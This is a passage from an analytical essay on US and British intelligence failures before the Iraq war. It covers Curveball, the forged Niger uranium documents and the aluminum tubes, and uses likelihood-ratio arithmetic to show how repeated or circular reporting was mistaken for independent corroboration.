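The ratio for both reports together is about 3.3. Further reports shrink the honest-mistake term but leave the 0.3 unchanged, because a fabricator is as willing to tell the story a hundred times as once. The ratio therefore can't exceed 1 divided by 0.3, however many reports there are.

In general, let *r* be the chance that the source is honest, *e* the chance that an honest source makes a false report when there is nothing to report, and *n* the number of reports. Then

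likelihood ratio = 1 / [(1 − *r*) + *r* × *e*ⁿ]

As *n* grows, *e*ⁿ shrinks toward zero, and the ratio approaches

1 / (1 − *r*)

Three independent sources of the same quality are far stronger evidence, because all three would have to be lying or mistaken for the claim to be false. Their ratios multiply, and 3.0 × 3.0 × 3.0 is about 27.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from even odds |
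|---|---|---|
| One report from one source | 3.0 | 75 percent |
| Any number of reports from that source | At most 3.3 | At most 77 percent |
| One report from each of three independent sources | 27 | 96 percent |

The next ninety-nine reports from the same man therefore add about two percentage points. In practice they may add even less, since an honest man who has misunderstood what he saw will repeat the mistake. A second person with independent knowledge would add much more.

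The assumption about fabricators may be too harsh. A man who wants asylum could invent a missile factory instead of a mobile laboratory. If only half of fabricators would choose the laboratory story, the story is better evidence that the teller is honest, and the ceiling rises from 3.3 to about 5.7. Starting from even odds, that gives a probability of 85 percent. But more reports from the same man don't raise this ceiling either.

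The starting odds matter too, and the analysts already thought that Iraq was probably continuing its biological program. Someone who starts at 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1, can reach 93 percent on Curveball's word alone, but they had most of that confidence before hearing from him. The Commission similarly blamed the biological error first of all on strong assumptions about Iraq, which led analysts to accept Curveball's reporting as sufficient for "high confidence".

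A long series of reports can also be valuable if someone uses it to test the source. A liar has to remember what he said, and a hundred detailed reports give him many chances to contradict himself. Suppose an honest source has a 0.8 chance of passing a thorough check for contradictions, and a fabricator has a 0.2 chance. If the source passes, the odds that he is honest rise from 7:3 to 28:3, a probability of about 90 percent, and the ceiling rises to about 10.

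The checks that people did make on Curveball raised doubts. DIA specialists on biological weapons wrote in an evaluation that inconsistencies compromised his reporting. The Defense HUMINT officer responsible for collecting that reporting could not tell Senate staff whether anyone had raised these concerns with the Germans. The foreign intelligence service that warned the CIA in April 2002 had also found inconsistencies.

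### A daily supply of confirmation

A reader can accidentally count one man as a hundred sources when the reports arrive over many months without showing who is behind them.

According to the Commission, analysts usually could not tell from a series of CIA reports whether one source had repeated himself or several sources had agreed. Policymakers had even less information about the sources. Some articles in the President's Daily Brief attributed information to multiple sources without making clear that it came very largely from one. The Brief also used information from one source months after a notice had identified him as a fabricator.

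The Commission remarked in this context that a daily drumbeat of reports from one source gives an impression of confirmation. Readers' questions could also add to the number of articles. When a senior official asked about an article, the agencies often sent out the answer as another article, so one official's questions could produce several. Other readers might then conclude that a great deal was happening.

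On the figures above, a reader who believed the first article should have been 75 percent confident, and no more than 77 percent confident after a hundred articles from the same source. A reader whose confidence grew with every article would have been far above that by the time the October estimate arrived, and might have read its claims as more certain than intended.

The chemical weapons analysts had drawn some of their confidence from the biological findings, so their judgment also depended partly on Curveball. Anyone who then took the chemical judgment as support for the biological one would have been counting his reports a second time.

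### What the corroboration showed

The analysts who defended Curveball cited more than the number of his reports. In December 2002 an assistant to John McLaughlin, Tenet's deputy, wrote a memorandum listing the support for him. The Commission reproduced five points from it: the technical detail of his reporting, intelligence that confirmed places he had described, Iraqi documents about "mobile fermentation", a test of his design by American contractors, and the report from the second source.

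Imagery analysts found the seven sites that Curveball had named, and a CIA analyst told Senate staff that this had looked like corroboration at the time. But the same analyst said the pictures showed no evidence of mobile plants at any of them. In the estimate, the agencies explained that Iraq had most likely moved the units after Curveball defected.

Correct descriptions of the sites were weak evidence that the man was honest. Suppose a man who had worked on mobile weapons plants would describe the sites correctly 95 percent of the time, and a man who had only visited or read about them might do so 90 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the chance that he is honest from 70 percent to 71. Analysts needed details that only a real participant would know.

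They seem to have had nothing of that kind. Two days before Powell's speech, CIA operations officers said that what WINPAC had corroborated was either in open literature or consisted of pictures of places that might not have been restricted.

The contractors' test had a similar weakness. In the memorandum, the assistant reported that the contractors had replicated the design and that "it works". Milton Leitenberg, an expert on biological weapons, later asked what they had built and whether it had produced any agent. FAS's *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* lists both questions as still unanswered. Even a complete success would have shown only that such a plant was possible, since an engineer can design a workable plant that nobody has built.

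The Iraqi documents were better evidence, because UN inspectors had obtained them without Curveball's help. They were two undated, handwritten notes, found in late 1995, on the letterhead of Iraq's military industry organization. The agencies took them to mean that Iraq had been considering mobile fermentation in the mid-1990s. The notes made Curveball's story more plausible, but they did not show that Iraq had built the plants or that he had worked on them.

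The memorandum also mentioned that several foreign services had judged him credible. At a 2001 meeting, every service present had called his core reporting reliable. But they were all assessing the same man's story, so their agreement did not count as several separate confirmations. The Commission warned more generally of circular reporting, in which one original claim returns through several channels and appears to confirm itself. It thought Western services had seemed unanimous about Iraq partly because they exchanged reports without details of the sources.

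### The wall at Djerf al-Naddaf

Satellite pictures provided one check that could distinguish a participant from an outsider. Curveball said he had worked at Djerf al-Naddaf, a site near Baghdad, and in 2001 he made the Germans a model and detailed sketches of it, which showed trailers driving in and out of the buildings. The satellite pictures showed a wall across the trailers' path that had been there since May 1997.

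Two foreign services pointed this out in 2001. According to the Commission, the American analysts "set that information aside" because they could not reconcile it with the rest of his story, which seemed plausible. They speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive American intelligence. They had some basis for calling it temporary, since information from 1998 indicated that the Iraqis had taken down part of the wall and rebuilt it. But that did not explain why a man who claimed to know the site well had left the wall out of his account.

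Suppose an honest worker would forget such a wall 5 percent of the time, while a man who had lost access before it went up would leave it out 80 percent of the time. The omission is 16 times as likely from the second man, so it lowers the odds that Curveball is honest from 7:3 to 7:48, a probability of about 13 percent. All his reports together can now multiply the odds of mobile laboratories by at most 1.15. Starting from even odds, a hundred of them can raise the probability only to about 53 percent.

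If the wall was a minor, temporary structure, an honest worker might leave it out more often, perhaps 30 percent of the time. The chance that Curveball is honest then falls to 47 percent instead of 13, and the ceiling falls to about 1.9. The wall would still have cancelled much of what the first report contributed.

Analysts avoided counting the wall against Curveball by attributing it to Iraqi deception. Iraq had deceived inspectors before, so the idea was not absurd. But they would also have accepted a picture with no wall as support for Curveball, so the picture couldn't test what he said.

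UN inspectors visited the site on February 9, 2003, four days after Powell's speech, and found that the wall was permanent. Analysts who went there after the invasion found it to be solid and six feet high.

### The dispute of December 2002

Before Powell's speech, people inside the CIA argued about whether to use Curveball at all. On December 19, 2002, McLaughlin's assistant called a meeting to settle the question. The argument was mainly between a WINPAC analyst and an officer from the operations division that dealt with the German service, whom Prados names as Margaret Henoch.

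Henoch argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball. Curveball's reporting had improved over time and then declined once he received the right to stay in Germany, as one might expect if he was trading stories for residence. In an e-mail before the meeting, she had conceded that he had some access to some of the information, but she thought he was embellishing. She also argued that the supposed corroboration showed only that he had been to the places in question, not that he knew of any weapons work.

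The WINPAC analyst answered that Curveball's information was detailed and technically accurate, that another source (the fourth) supported it, and that Henoch did not know the reporting well enough to judge it. The assistant regarded the analyst as the "master" of the case and summarized the meeting in the memorandum that listed the points in Curveball's favor, with the doubts further down.

Henoch's superior, Tyler Drumheller, told the Commission that over lunch in the early autumn of 2002, a representative of the German service had said Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator. According to Tenet's memoir, which Prados cites, the representative later denied using the word "fabricator" and said he had warned only that Curveball was a single source whose information no one could verify. Even this milder warning contradicted the impression that readers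 of the estimate would get.

Drumheller passed the warning on but thought it "no big deal" because he assumed the analysts had other streams of reporting. He told the Commission he could not imagine that Curveball was "it". James Pavitt, who ran CIA operations, also said he had not understood how much depended on Curveball. The officers who most doubted Curveball did not know how little other reporting there was, and the WINPAC analysts, who did know, trusted him.

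On January 27, 2003, the CIA's office in Germany warned headquarters that no one had been able to verify Curveball's information. On February 4, the official who had met him objected by e-mail to making him the backbone of the case. The Iraq task force's deputy chief replied that the war would happen regardless of what Curveball had said. He later told Senate staff that he had been trying to calm a friend, that the objections were not new, and that he had assumed the analysts had already dealt with them.

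The next day, Powell described to the UN Security Council an eyewitness who had supervised a mobile plant and three more sources who supported the account. They were the same four sources as before, including the major whom Defense HUMINT had declared a fabricator. Tenet and McLaughlin both denied being told before the speech that Curveball might be inventing his story. The Commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard some doubts, though perhaps not in detail. It found no evidence that the CIA's leaders had passed any doubts to Powell.

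### The reports that stayed in the files

The major's report stayed in circulation because Defense HUMINT never issued a recall, which was needed to withdraw the reports that had already gone out. In May 2002 Defense HUMINT did issue a fabrication notice, which warns readers that a source invents information, but it did not attach the notice electronically to the original report.

An analyst who found the report in a database therefore saw nothing wrong with it. To avoid using it, the analyst had to remember the notice and recognize that the report came from the same man, which was not always obvious from the text. Analysts began using the major's information again in July 2002. In the October estimate, they cited him through a *Vanity Fair* article, where he appeared as an unnamed defector.

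The same thing happened during the preparations for Powell's speech. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two of the meetings, but told Senate staff that he had not realized the passage came from that source. The official who had met Curveball did recognize the major, and wrote in his February 4 e-mail that the major had been deemed a fabricator. The deputy chief took this for hyperbole and thought WINPAC would have known about a formal notice if there had been one.

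Once a source is known to invent his information, his report should have a likelihood ratio of 1, but a person who counts sources will still count him. In this case the error was also hard to correct, because the agencies had no system for tracing which papers and briefings had used which reports. The reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger lasted instead because for months the CIA did not check the forged documents behind them.

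Curveball's own reports stayed in use even longer. In April and May 2003, American and allied forces found two trailers in Iraq. Officials showed Curveball photographs of them, and he picked out components that he said resembled those on the mobile plants he had described. In May the CIA called the trailers probable mobile plants and cited them as evidence that Iraq had been hiding a biological weapons program. The Iraq Survey Group later judged that they were almost certainly built to make hydrogen. Curveball had supplied the description that made the trailers look suspicious, so his recognition of them was not a second piece of evidence.

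That summer and autumn, CIA analysts in Iraq began checking the man himself. The supposed designers of the mobile plants did not know who he was. His supervisors said he had been fired in 1995, the year he claimed the program began. His family said he had been abroad during the 1998 accident, and travel records confirmed this. By the end of October 2003, the analysts had concluded that his reporting was "all false".

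Others at the CIA still defended him. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* (2005) reports that one analyst who argued that he had lied was forced out of the office. The BND finally let the CIA question him in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and the Americans recalled all his reports. The Commission found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress had directed him, and the CIA thought he had lied to get asylum.

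## How separate reports on Niger uranium rested on the same forged papers

All of Curveball's reports reached Washington from one German service, so an analyst who asked could have learned that they came from one man. The claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger was harder to trace, because officials in Italy, France and Britain all vouched for it. The Italians and the French were relying on the same forged papers, and the British did not disclose their sources. In circular reporting like this, repetition of a claim can look like confirmation, even if only the person who started it lied.

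Niger, in West Africa, exports yellowcake, a uranium concentrate that needs further processing before use in a reactor or a bomb. The claim that Iraq sought uranium from Niger was a minor part of the case for an Iraqi nuclear program. The agencies left it out of their key judgments in October 2002, and only the Energy Department relied on it when it voted that Iraq was rebuilding the program.

### Three reports and a trip to Niger

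On October 15, 2001, the CIA circulated a foreign intelligence service's report that Niger planned to send Iraq several tons of uranium. The official inquiries do not name the service, which was SISMI, Italy's military intelligence agency. A second report, in February 2002, contained what the service called the "verbatim text" of a July 2000 agreement to sell 500 tons a year. A third followed in March. The CIA did not know how the service had obtained any of this information.

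The detail of the second report impressed CIA and DIA analysts. INR analysts doubted it, because a French-led consortium controlled Niger's mines and Iraq would have run a high risk of getting caught.

Several analysts also noticed that the report matched older intelligence. In 1999 the agencies had learned that Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican, Wissam al-Zahawie, was planning to visit Niger, and the new report mentioned the same visit. He made the trip in February 1999. But the match was weak evidence, like Curveball's correct descriptions of sites, because a forger could also have known about the trip.

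Vice President Dick Cheney asked for the CIA's view. The agency answered on February 14 that the information came "exclusively" from one foreign service and lacked crucial details. It then sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador to Gabon with contacts in Niger, to make inquiries.

Niger's former prime minister, Ibrahim Mayaki, told Wilson that he knew of no uranium contract with any rogue state. But he also described meeting an Iraqi delegation in June 1999 to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean yellowcake. He had let the matter drop because of UN sanctions.

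INR's analysts thought Wilson's findings supported their doubts. Most analysts at the CIA and DIA reasonably gave the denials little weight, since they expected Niger to deny a secret sale whether or not it had made one. They were more interested in the delegation, and the CIA officer who graded the report thought Mayaki's story partly confirmed the earlier reporting.

Nothing suggests that Mayaki got his story from the forged papers. But he described a different event from the supposed contract, and he was guessing at what his visitors wanted. Wilson later told Senate staff that Mayaki had steered the conversation away from trade.

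A year later, American officials told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors were looking for signs of a nuclear program in Iraq, that "two streams of reporting" suggested an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. The first was the three reports, and the second was the account of Wilson's trip. Someone who heard only that phrase could easily have thought two sources had described the same deal.

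### How the claim came back from London

In a white paper on Iraq's weapons published on September 24, 2002, the British government said it had intelligence that Iraq had sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa. The CIA had raised doubts about the reporting beforehand, according to an agency chronology of April 2003 attached to the Office of the Vice President's *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal*. The British answered that they had corroborating evidence, but they did not share it.

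A week later the American agencies wrote in their own estimate that Iraq had begun "vigorously trying to procure uranium ore and yellowcake". They cited the Niger reports and others about Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. INR called the African claims "highly dubious", but an editing mistake put this dissent about 60 pages away from the passage. On October 2, the CIA's deputy director told senators that the British had "stretched a little bit" and that the reports were not very credible. Within days, Tenet persuaded the White House to cut the uranium claim from a speech Bush was to give in Cincinnati.

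In December WINPAC's analysts faulted Iraq's weapons declaration to the UN for not acknowledging efforts to get uranium from Niger, and noted that the British had raised the same point. The State Department repeated the charge in a public fact sheet. In January 2003 Bush told Congress, in a written report that drew on WINPAC's critique, that Iraq had failed to declare its attempts to acquire uranium. Iraq was now accused of the omission as well, although the omission was suspicious only if the original claim was true.

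France also seemed to confirm the story. In November 2002 a French official told the State Department that his government believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, though none had been shipped. In March 2003 the IAEA's chief inspector for Iraq's nuclear program told American diplomats that the French had relied on the same documents as the Americans and now appeared "embarrassed".

An early draft of the 2003 State of the Union address had Bush saying "we know" that Saddam Hussein had recently sought uranium in Africa. WINPAC's director and a White House official agreed that it would be better to cite the British white paper, which was already public, to protect classified information. In the speech on January 28, Bush therefore said that the British government "has learned" of the attempt. Listeners could reasonably take this for a separate British discovery, but the two officials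 had not discussed whether the claim was credible when they chose the wording. Nobody in the intelligence agencies asked the White House to remove the sentence, and the CIA's nuclear analysts still thought Iraq was probably seeking African uranium.

### A Wednesday that was a Friday

By then the CIA had missed a good opportunity to check. On October 9, 2002, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome copies of papers about the supposed sale. Her source wanted 15,000 euros for their publication. The CIA told the embassy that these were the papers behind the agency's February report, and the embassy sent copies to the State Department.

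INR's nuclear analyst was immediately suspicious. One paper in the bundle had the same stamp as the uranium papers and described a military campaign against the major powers, run through Niger's embassy in Rome, with Iraq and Iran on the same side. INR offered copies to the other agencies on October 16, and a CIA officer apparently took a set back to the office and filed it.

The CIA's analysts thought they already had the text, so they did not ask for copies. They were right that the papers contained no new claim about Iraq, but a transcript has no letterhead, stamps or signatures, so it can't show whether a document is genuine. The analysts obtained copies in mid-January, and the February translation hid further clues, such as errors of grammar and format.

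American officials gave the papers to the IAEA on February 4, 2003. Inspectors compared them with genuine correspondence from Niger's government and concluded within a month that the papers were forgeries. According to the WMD Commission, the signatures were forged, some officials had the wrong titles, and the agreement cited an outdated law. The forger also wrote "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday.

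One of the CIA's three reports contained the same wrong weekday, although no analyst seems to have noticed. A shared mistake is much better evidence of a common origin than a shared fact. Suppose a careful official writes the wrong weekday one time in 50, with each of the six wrong days equally likely. If one document has "Wednesday" by mistake, a second document written independently would have the same mistake about one time in 300. A copy would almost always have it, so the match is about 300 times as likely if the two texts share an origin.

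Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director, announced the forgery to the UN Security Council on March 7. According to the Iraq Inquiry, a later British investigation of the war, he also reported no indication that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990. In early April the CIA recalled the three reports. In a June 17 memorandum, its analysts told Tenet that they no longer believed there was "sufficient other reporting" to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium from abroad. The CIA did not distribute the memorandum outside the agency.

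The table shows the basis for each claim and how much support remained once the forgery was known.

| Claim | Basis | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Three Italian reports, 2001–2002 | The forged papers | Nothing |
| Niger passage in the October 2002 estimate | The Italian reports | Nothing |
| French statement, November 2002 | The forged papers | Nothing |
| State of the Union, January 2003 | The British white paper | Whatever the British evidence was worth |
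| British white paper, September 2002 | Undisclosed intelligence | Disputed |
| Report on Wilson's trip, March 2002 | Former officials in Niger | Mayaki's guess about the delegation |
| US Navy report of uranium for Iraq in a Benin warehouse, November 2002 | Two informants | Very little: an American officer saw only cotton bales |
| Reporting on the ambassador's trip, 1999 | Earlier intelligence, later confirmed by Iraq | A real visit whose purpose is disputed |

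The officer who inspected the warehouse had no radiation detector, so he could not rule out uranium behind the cotton. But a foreign service also reported that the uranium stored there was bound for France. Even so, the DIA cited the Navy report in June 2003 to support the claim that Iraq had sought African uranium.

### The British defense

After the forgery became public, Tony Blair, the British prime minister, insisted that Britain's evidence had come from "separate intelligence", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004). A committee under Lord Butler that reviewed British intelligence on weapons of mass destruction agreed with him in July 2004. Its report, the Butler Review, called the white paper's claim "well-founded" and said the same of Bush's sentence.

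The committee began with the ambassador's visit. Uranium made up almost three-quarters of Niger's exports, and Iraq had bought ore there before. The 1991 war had badly damaged Iraq's own uranium plants, so a secret program would have needed imports. During 2002 Britain received reports from additional sources that the visit had been meant to negotiate a purchase, although the sources disagreed about whether Niger had agreed to sell. There was also separate intelligence that Iraq had asked about uranium in the Congo. The committee stressed that Britain had claimed only that Iraq sought uranium, not that it had bought any. It concluded that the forgery did not undermine this claim, because Britain did not have the forged papers when it made its assessment.

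Outsiders can examine the visit more closely than the rest of this evidence. Zahawie told the IAEA that he had gone to invite Niger's president to Iraq, as part of a trip to four African countries. Excerpts from his travel report supported this, and Iraq had given the same explanation before the inspectors showed it any details from the papers. The IAEA told Butler's committee that it still could not prove Iraq had never sought uranium. An ambassador could have made this trip whether or not he was secretly planning a purchase, so the visit alone is weak evidence. The British case depends mainly on the undisclosed reports from 2002.

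Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) told a parliamentary committee it had "two independent sources", according to *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, part of the Iraq Inquiry's report. SIS said the IAEA's finding "did not affect" its judgment of the second source, which leaves open whether it affected its judgment of the first. The committee called SIS's view reasonable. In November 2003 the Foreign Office said the evidence was separate from the forged papers, was still under review, and had not gone to the CIA.

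Britain's intelligence could have come from the forged papers even though, as Butler's committee noted, Britain did not have them. The CIA did not have them either when it issued its three reports, all of which rested on them. Britain's sources could have read the papers or spoken to someone who had. The committee saw the secret intelligence and may have ruled this out, but it did not explain publicly how.

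The CIA's June 2003 memorandum does not settle the matter, because the analysts who wrote it had not seen the British evidence. The Iraq Survey Group's postwar findings are more useful. *The search for WMD*, another part of the Inquiry's report, notes that the Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. The only offer the Group found was one Iraq had turned down because of sanctions. A few inconclusive conversations might have left no trace, and Iraqi officials had reasons to deny them. Still, the postwar evidence suggests that Iraq probably did not try to buy uranium from Niger. The British claim could have been well-founded on the intelligence available in 2002 even if it was wrong.

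### Judging independence when the source is secret

Parliamentarians learned little more. Lynne Jones and Llew Smith had submitted their doubts to Butler's committee. In *The Butler Review*, Jones called the committee's conclusions on uranium inadequate. In September 2004 Lord Avebury asked whether the government accepted the ambassador's explanation and, if not, whether it had given the IAEA more evidence. Hansard (2004) records that the minister referred him to Butler's review.

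Blair, the Foreign Office and two committees all vouched for the British evidence. The committees' support is some reason to trust it, because they could question SIS after the forgery became public. But all four were judging the same material, as were the foreign services that vouched for Curveball.

An outsider can still give the British claim some weight. Suppose the probability that Iraq sought uranium in Niger starts at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. If Britain's evidence is separate from the forged papers, suppose Britain had an 80 percent chance of making the claim if Iraq sought uranium and a 20 percent chance if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is then 4, which raises the probability to 50 percent. If the evidence comes from the forged papers, suppose the chance of the claim was 80 percent either way. The probability then stays at 20 percent.

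Now suppose the outsider thinks these two origins are equally likely. If Iraq did not seek uranium, the chance that Britain makes the claim anyway is

(0.5 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.5

The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.5, or 1.6, and the probability rises only to about 29 percent. If trust in Butler's committee raises the chance of a separate origin to 90 percent, the ratio is about 3.1 and the probability about 43 percent. Even moderate doubt about a report's origin can therefore remove much of its value as evidence.

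An intelligence service can help its allies judge whether its reporting is independent without naming its source. In February 2003 the CIA asked a foreign service to confirm that its information about a 1999 uranium deal had not come from another service. The service replied that the information was of "national origin" and that it had no copy of the contract. The question was sensible, but the answer could not exclude a common source, because a forger can offer the same papers to several services. The CIA also needed to know whether the service's source had seen the papers or heard about them.

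## How one assumption tied separate indicators together

Italian and French officials made the same mistake about Niger because both relied on the same forged papers. Separate reports can also mislead together when all of them are true and none was copied from another. Iraq did try to buy aluminum tubes, magnets and balancing machines, and it kept many of its former nuclear scientists employed. But these facts pointed to a bomb only if one assumed that Iraq was running secret weapons programs. When several facts count as evidence only under the same assumption, that assumption is a shared premise, and if it is false, none of them is evidence.

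Analysts assumed that Iraq had active weapons programs and was hiding them. They had reasons for both beliefs, because before the 1991 war Iraq had hidden a nuclear program far larger than any intelligence agency suspected. But when analysts found few signs of a program, they could blame concealment and go on believing the program existed. The Senate Intelligence Committee called this a "self-reinforcing premise".

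### Tubes for rockets or for centrifuges

In March 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy at least 60,000 tubes made of a strong aluminum alloy, 7075-T6. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas inside a fast-turning tube called a rotor. On April 10 the CIA wrote that the tubes Iraq wanted had "little use" except in enrichment. The next day the Energy Department wrote that Iraq more likely wanted them for something else, such as conventional weapons. The department came to think they were for the Nasser 81, an 81-millimeter artillery rocket that Iraq had copied from the Italian Medusa. The two agencies were still arguing when the war began.

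Iraq had declared its rocket tubes to the IAEA in 1996, when inspectors found more than 66,000 of them at a military factory. The table compares those tubes with the ones Iraq wanted in 2001 and with three centrifuge rotors, using measurements the Senate Intelligence Committee collected.

| Tube | Length | Inside diameter | Outside diameter | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes Iraq sought in 2001 and 2002 | 900 mm | 74.4 mm | 81 mm | 3.3 mm |
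| Rocket tubes Iraq declared in 1996 | 900 mm | 74.4 mm | 81 mm | 3.3 mm |
| Rotor of Iraq's own early centrifuge | 651 mm | 84 mm | 96 mm | 6 mm |
| Rotor of the Beams centrifuge (1940s) | About 900 mm | 69.9 mm | 76.2 mm | 3.2 mm |
| Rotor of the Zippe centrifuge (1960) | 332 mm | 74.2 mm | 76.2 mm | 1 mm |

The new tubes matched the rocket in every measurement and in alloy. To match them to a centrifuge, CIA analysts took the inside diameter from the Zippe design and the length and wall thickness from the Beams design. When Energy Department analysts asked which machine Iraq meant to build, a CIA analyst replied that the Iraqis were "tricky" and that one could not speculate.

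The October 2002 estimate contained a similar chart but omitted the rocket. The chart listed the Zippe rotor's wall as 2.8 millimeters thick, although Gernot Zippe had told the Energy Department that his walls were no thicker than 1 millimeter. A text box elsewhere in the estimate mentioned, though, that inspectors had once found tubes of "apparently similar dimensions".

The drafters also thought Iraq was paying too much for ordinary rocket parts. They wrote that it had agreed to pay "up to" $17.50 a tube, which suggested a project of national importance. An American manufacturer quoted an Energy Department analyst $19.27 for a tube made without the strict tolerances Iraq wanted. Most reports put Iraq's price at $15 or $16, below the estimate's figure.

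The tolerances (how far a tube may differ from its specified size) were better evidence, because they were tighter than a rocket needs. But American rocket engineers told the Committee that the tubes were "perfectly usable" for rockets, and that an inexperienced designer might well ask for too much precision. The tolerances were also looser than those Iraq had used for its centrifuges before 1991. And the tubes would have needed substantial reworking to serve as rotors, which would have wasted much of the precision Iraq was paying for.

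A centrifuge plant made from these tubes would have been impractical. One Energy Department analyst's first reaction was that if Iraq really wanted to make centrifuges this way, "we should just give them the tubes." According to the WMD Commission, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would also have needed end caps and bearings for every rotor, and the Committee received no reports that Iraq was trying to buy them.

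Every agency agreed that Iraq could adapt the tubes for centrifuges. CIA analysts argued that Iraq would build whatever design it could, even if better ones existed, and that aluminum rotors were the only kind it had made without much foreign help. That was a reasonable argument for keeping the possibility open, but not for calling the tubes "compelling evidence" of a nuclear program, as most agencies did.

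After the war, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes, but it found some details that didn't fit neatly. For instance, Iraq had accepted lower-quality domestic tubes for the same rocket shortly before the invasion, so it may never have needed the strict specifications. The group attributed those specifications largely to bureaucracy. Engineers afraid of a demanding boss had tightened them to try to improve the rocket's accuracy, or to look as if they were doing so.

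### One center's mistake, counted several times

The CIA's analysts had support from NGIC, the Army's center for conventional weapons, which should have known the most about rockets. NGIC judged in September 2002 that the tubes were "highly unlikely" to be rocket casings, and the WMD Commission found that this judgment had made CIA analysts more confident in their own.

But NGIC's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's Nasser 81 rocket. The Energy Department had published them in August 2001, but the two said they had not received its report. They thought the tube walls were too thick for a rocket, although the Nasser 81's walls were exactly that thick. NGIC also considered the alloy unusual, but later acknowledged to the Senate Intelligence Committee that light rockets typically use it.

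The CIA could have discovered the mistake by getting the specifications of the Medusa, as one of its officers suggested. In early September 2002, the agency decided that it didn't need them because it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. A CIA analyst, however, told Senate staff that he had asked a foreign government service for them twice and received nothing. Either way, the agency did not have the specifications until well after the invasion.

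That same month the CIA hired outside experts to examine the question. The agency's defense, carried by National Review, describes a "red team" from Oak Ridge National Laboratory who had built centrifuges and found the tubes better suited to nuclear use than to anything else. These were apparently the contractors whose work the Committee reviewed. The contractors received material from the CIA on September 16, including NGIC's analysis, and delivered their paper the next day without discussing the data with any other agency. Their experience qualified them to judge whether a tube could be a rotor, but they cited NGIC on whether it could be a rocket.

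A reader of the estimate could therefore count NGIC, the CIA and the contractors as three expert opinions against the rocket explanation, though two of them depended on the third. The DIA was not much more independent. It had sided with the CIA in August 2001 after finding the CIA's presentation "very compelling", and it represented NGIC at the meeting on the draft. The agencies that intercept communications and interpret satellite pictures also agreed, but neither specializes in rockets or centrifuges.

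The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) complained that the agencies' process for reaching agreement had let weak evidence dominate strong evidence. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the unclassified version of the estimate, which the public saw, mentioned only that some "specialists" disagreed about the tubes, when entire agencies had dissented.

### What the magnets, machines and scientists showed

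The tubes were the main evidence for a revived nuclear program, but the estimate listed several other signs. The table compares how the estimate presented each of these signs with what the Committee and the Commission found in the underlying reports.

| Sign | As the estimate presented it | What the reports showed |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets | Iraq wanted to make centrifuge magnets, with many staff from its old centrifuge program | Iraq wanted a magnet production line, probably for missiles; the staff came from a different enrichment program that used large magnets |
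| Balancing machines | Iraq was buying equipment for centrifuge work through a company that also sought tubes | The machines had ordinary industrial uses, and such companies often handled unrelated orders |
| Scientists | Iraq had recently moved many nuclear scientists back to its Atomic Energy Commission | Many had been there for years; some managers changed jobs under a government-wide rule |
| New facilities | The Atomic Energy Commission was expanding its laboratories, factories and purchasing networks | One report described a new office building and a planned technical school |
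| Saddam's interest | He had told the Atomic Energy Commission that its responsibilities had doubled | He had said so in a televised speech praising pharmaceutical research |

Without the premise, these reports show a country that was building missiles, repairing its industry and giving its physicists work. Some were even evidence against a revived program. In one report from September 2001, an employee of the Atomic Energy Commission complained that the nuclear program had been stalled since the Gulf War.

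The signs had some value as evidence. Iraq did keep together people who could have restarted a program, and the Committee found that evidence compelling. But Iraq had already grouped the scientists before 1998, so the grouping could not show that anything had changed by 2002.

Several weak signs can make a strong case if they are independent. Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 4 that Iraq is rebuilding its nuclear program and then learns of four signs. Each has a 0.8 chance of appearing if Iraq is rebuilding, and the analyst thinks each has only a 0.4 chance if it is not. Each sign then has a likelihood ratio of 2, so together they multiply the odds by 16 and raise the probability from 20 percent to 80 percent.

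That calculation takes it for granted that such signs are uncommon in an Iraq without a nuclear program. Suppose there is an even chance that this is wrong, and that missile work and ordinary industry would produce each sign with a 0.8 chance anyway. If Iraq is not rebuilding, the chance of seeing all four is

(0.5 × 0.4⁴) + (0.5 × 0.8⁴) = about 0.218

If Iraq is rebuilding, the chance of seeing all four signs is 0.8⁴, or about 0.410. The ratio is therefore 0.410 divided by 0.218, or about 1.9, which raises the probability that Iraq is rebuilding to only 32 percent. More signs of the same kind cannot raise the ratio above 2. Curveball's reports had a similar ceiling because they came from one man, but signs from four unconnected sources can also have one if the same doubt applies to all of them, as it does here.

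### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Every agency that took a position, except the State Department's INR, agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, but they relied on different evidence. The CIA and the DIA relied mainly on the tubes. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence and relied on the magnets, the balancing machines, the scientists, activity at suspect sites and the African uranium reports, to which the other agencies gave little weight.

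According to the WMD Commission, the department conceded that it had no evidence the magnets were for a nuclear program. The officer in charge of the nuclear section told the Commission that at the drafting meeting he asked the department to explain its reasoning and did not fully understand the answer. Another former senior official said the department's position "made sense politically but not substantively".

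The Energy Department and the other agencies reached the same conclusion, but each side rejected the other's main argument, so their agreement added less support than agreement from different evidence usually does. A reader who trusted the Energy Department on centrifuges, its specialty, and the other agencies on African uranium would have set aside both the tubes and the Niger reports. That left the magnets, the machines, the scientists and the suspect sites, and the Commission did not find this evidence persuasive. Such a reader would have ended up close to the position of INR, the one agency that voted no.

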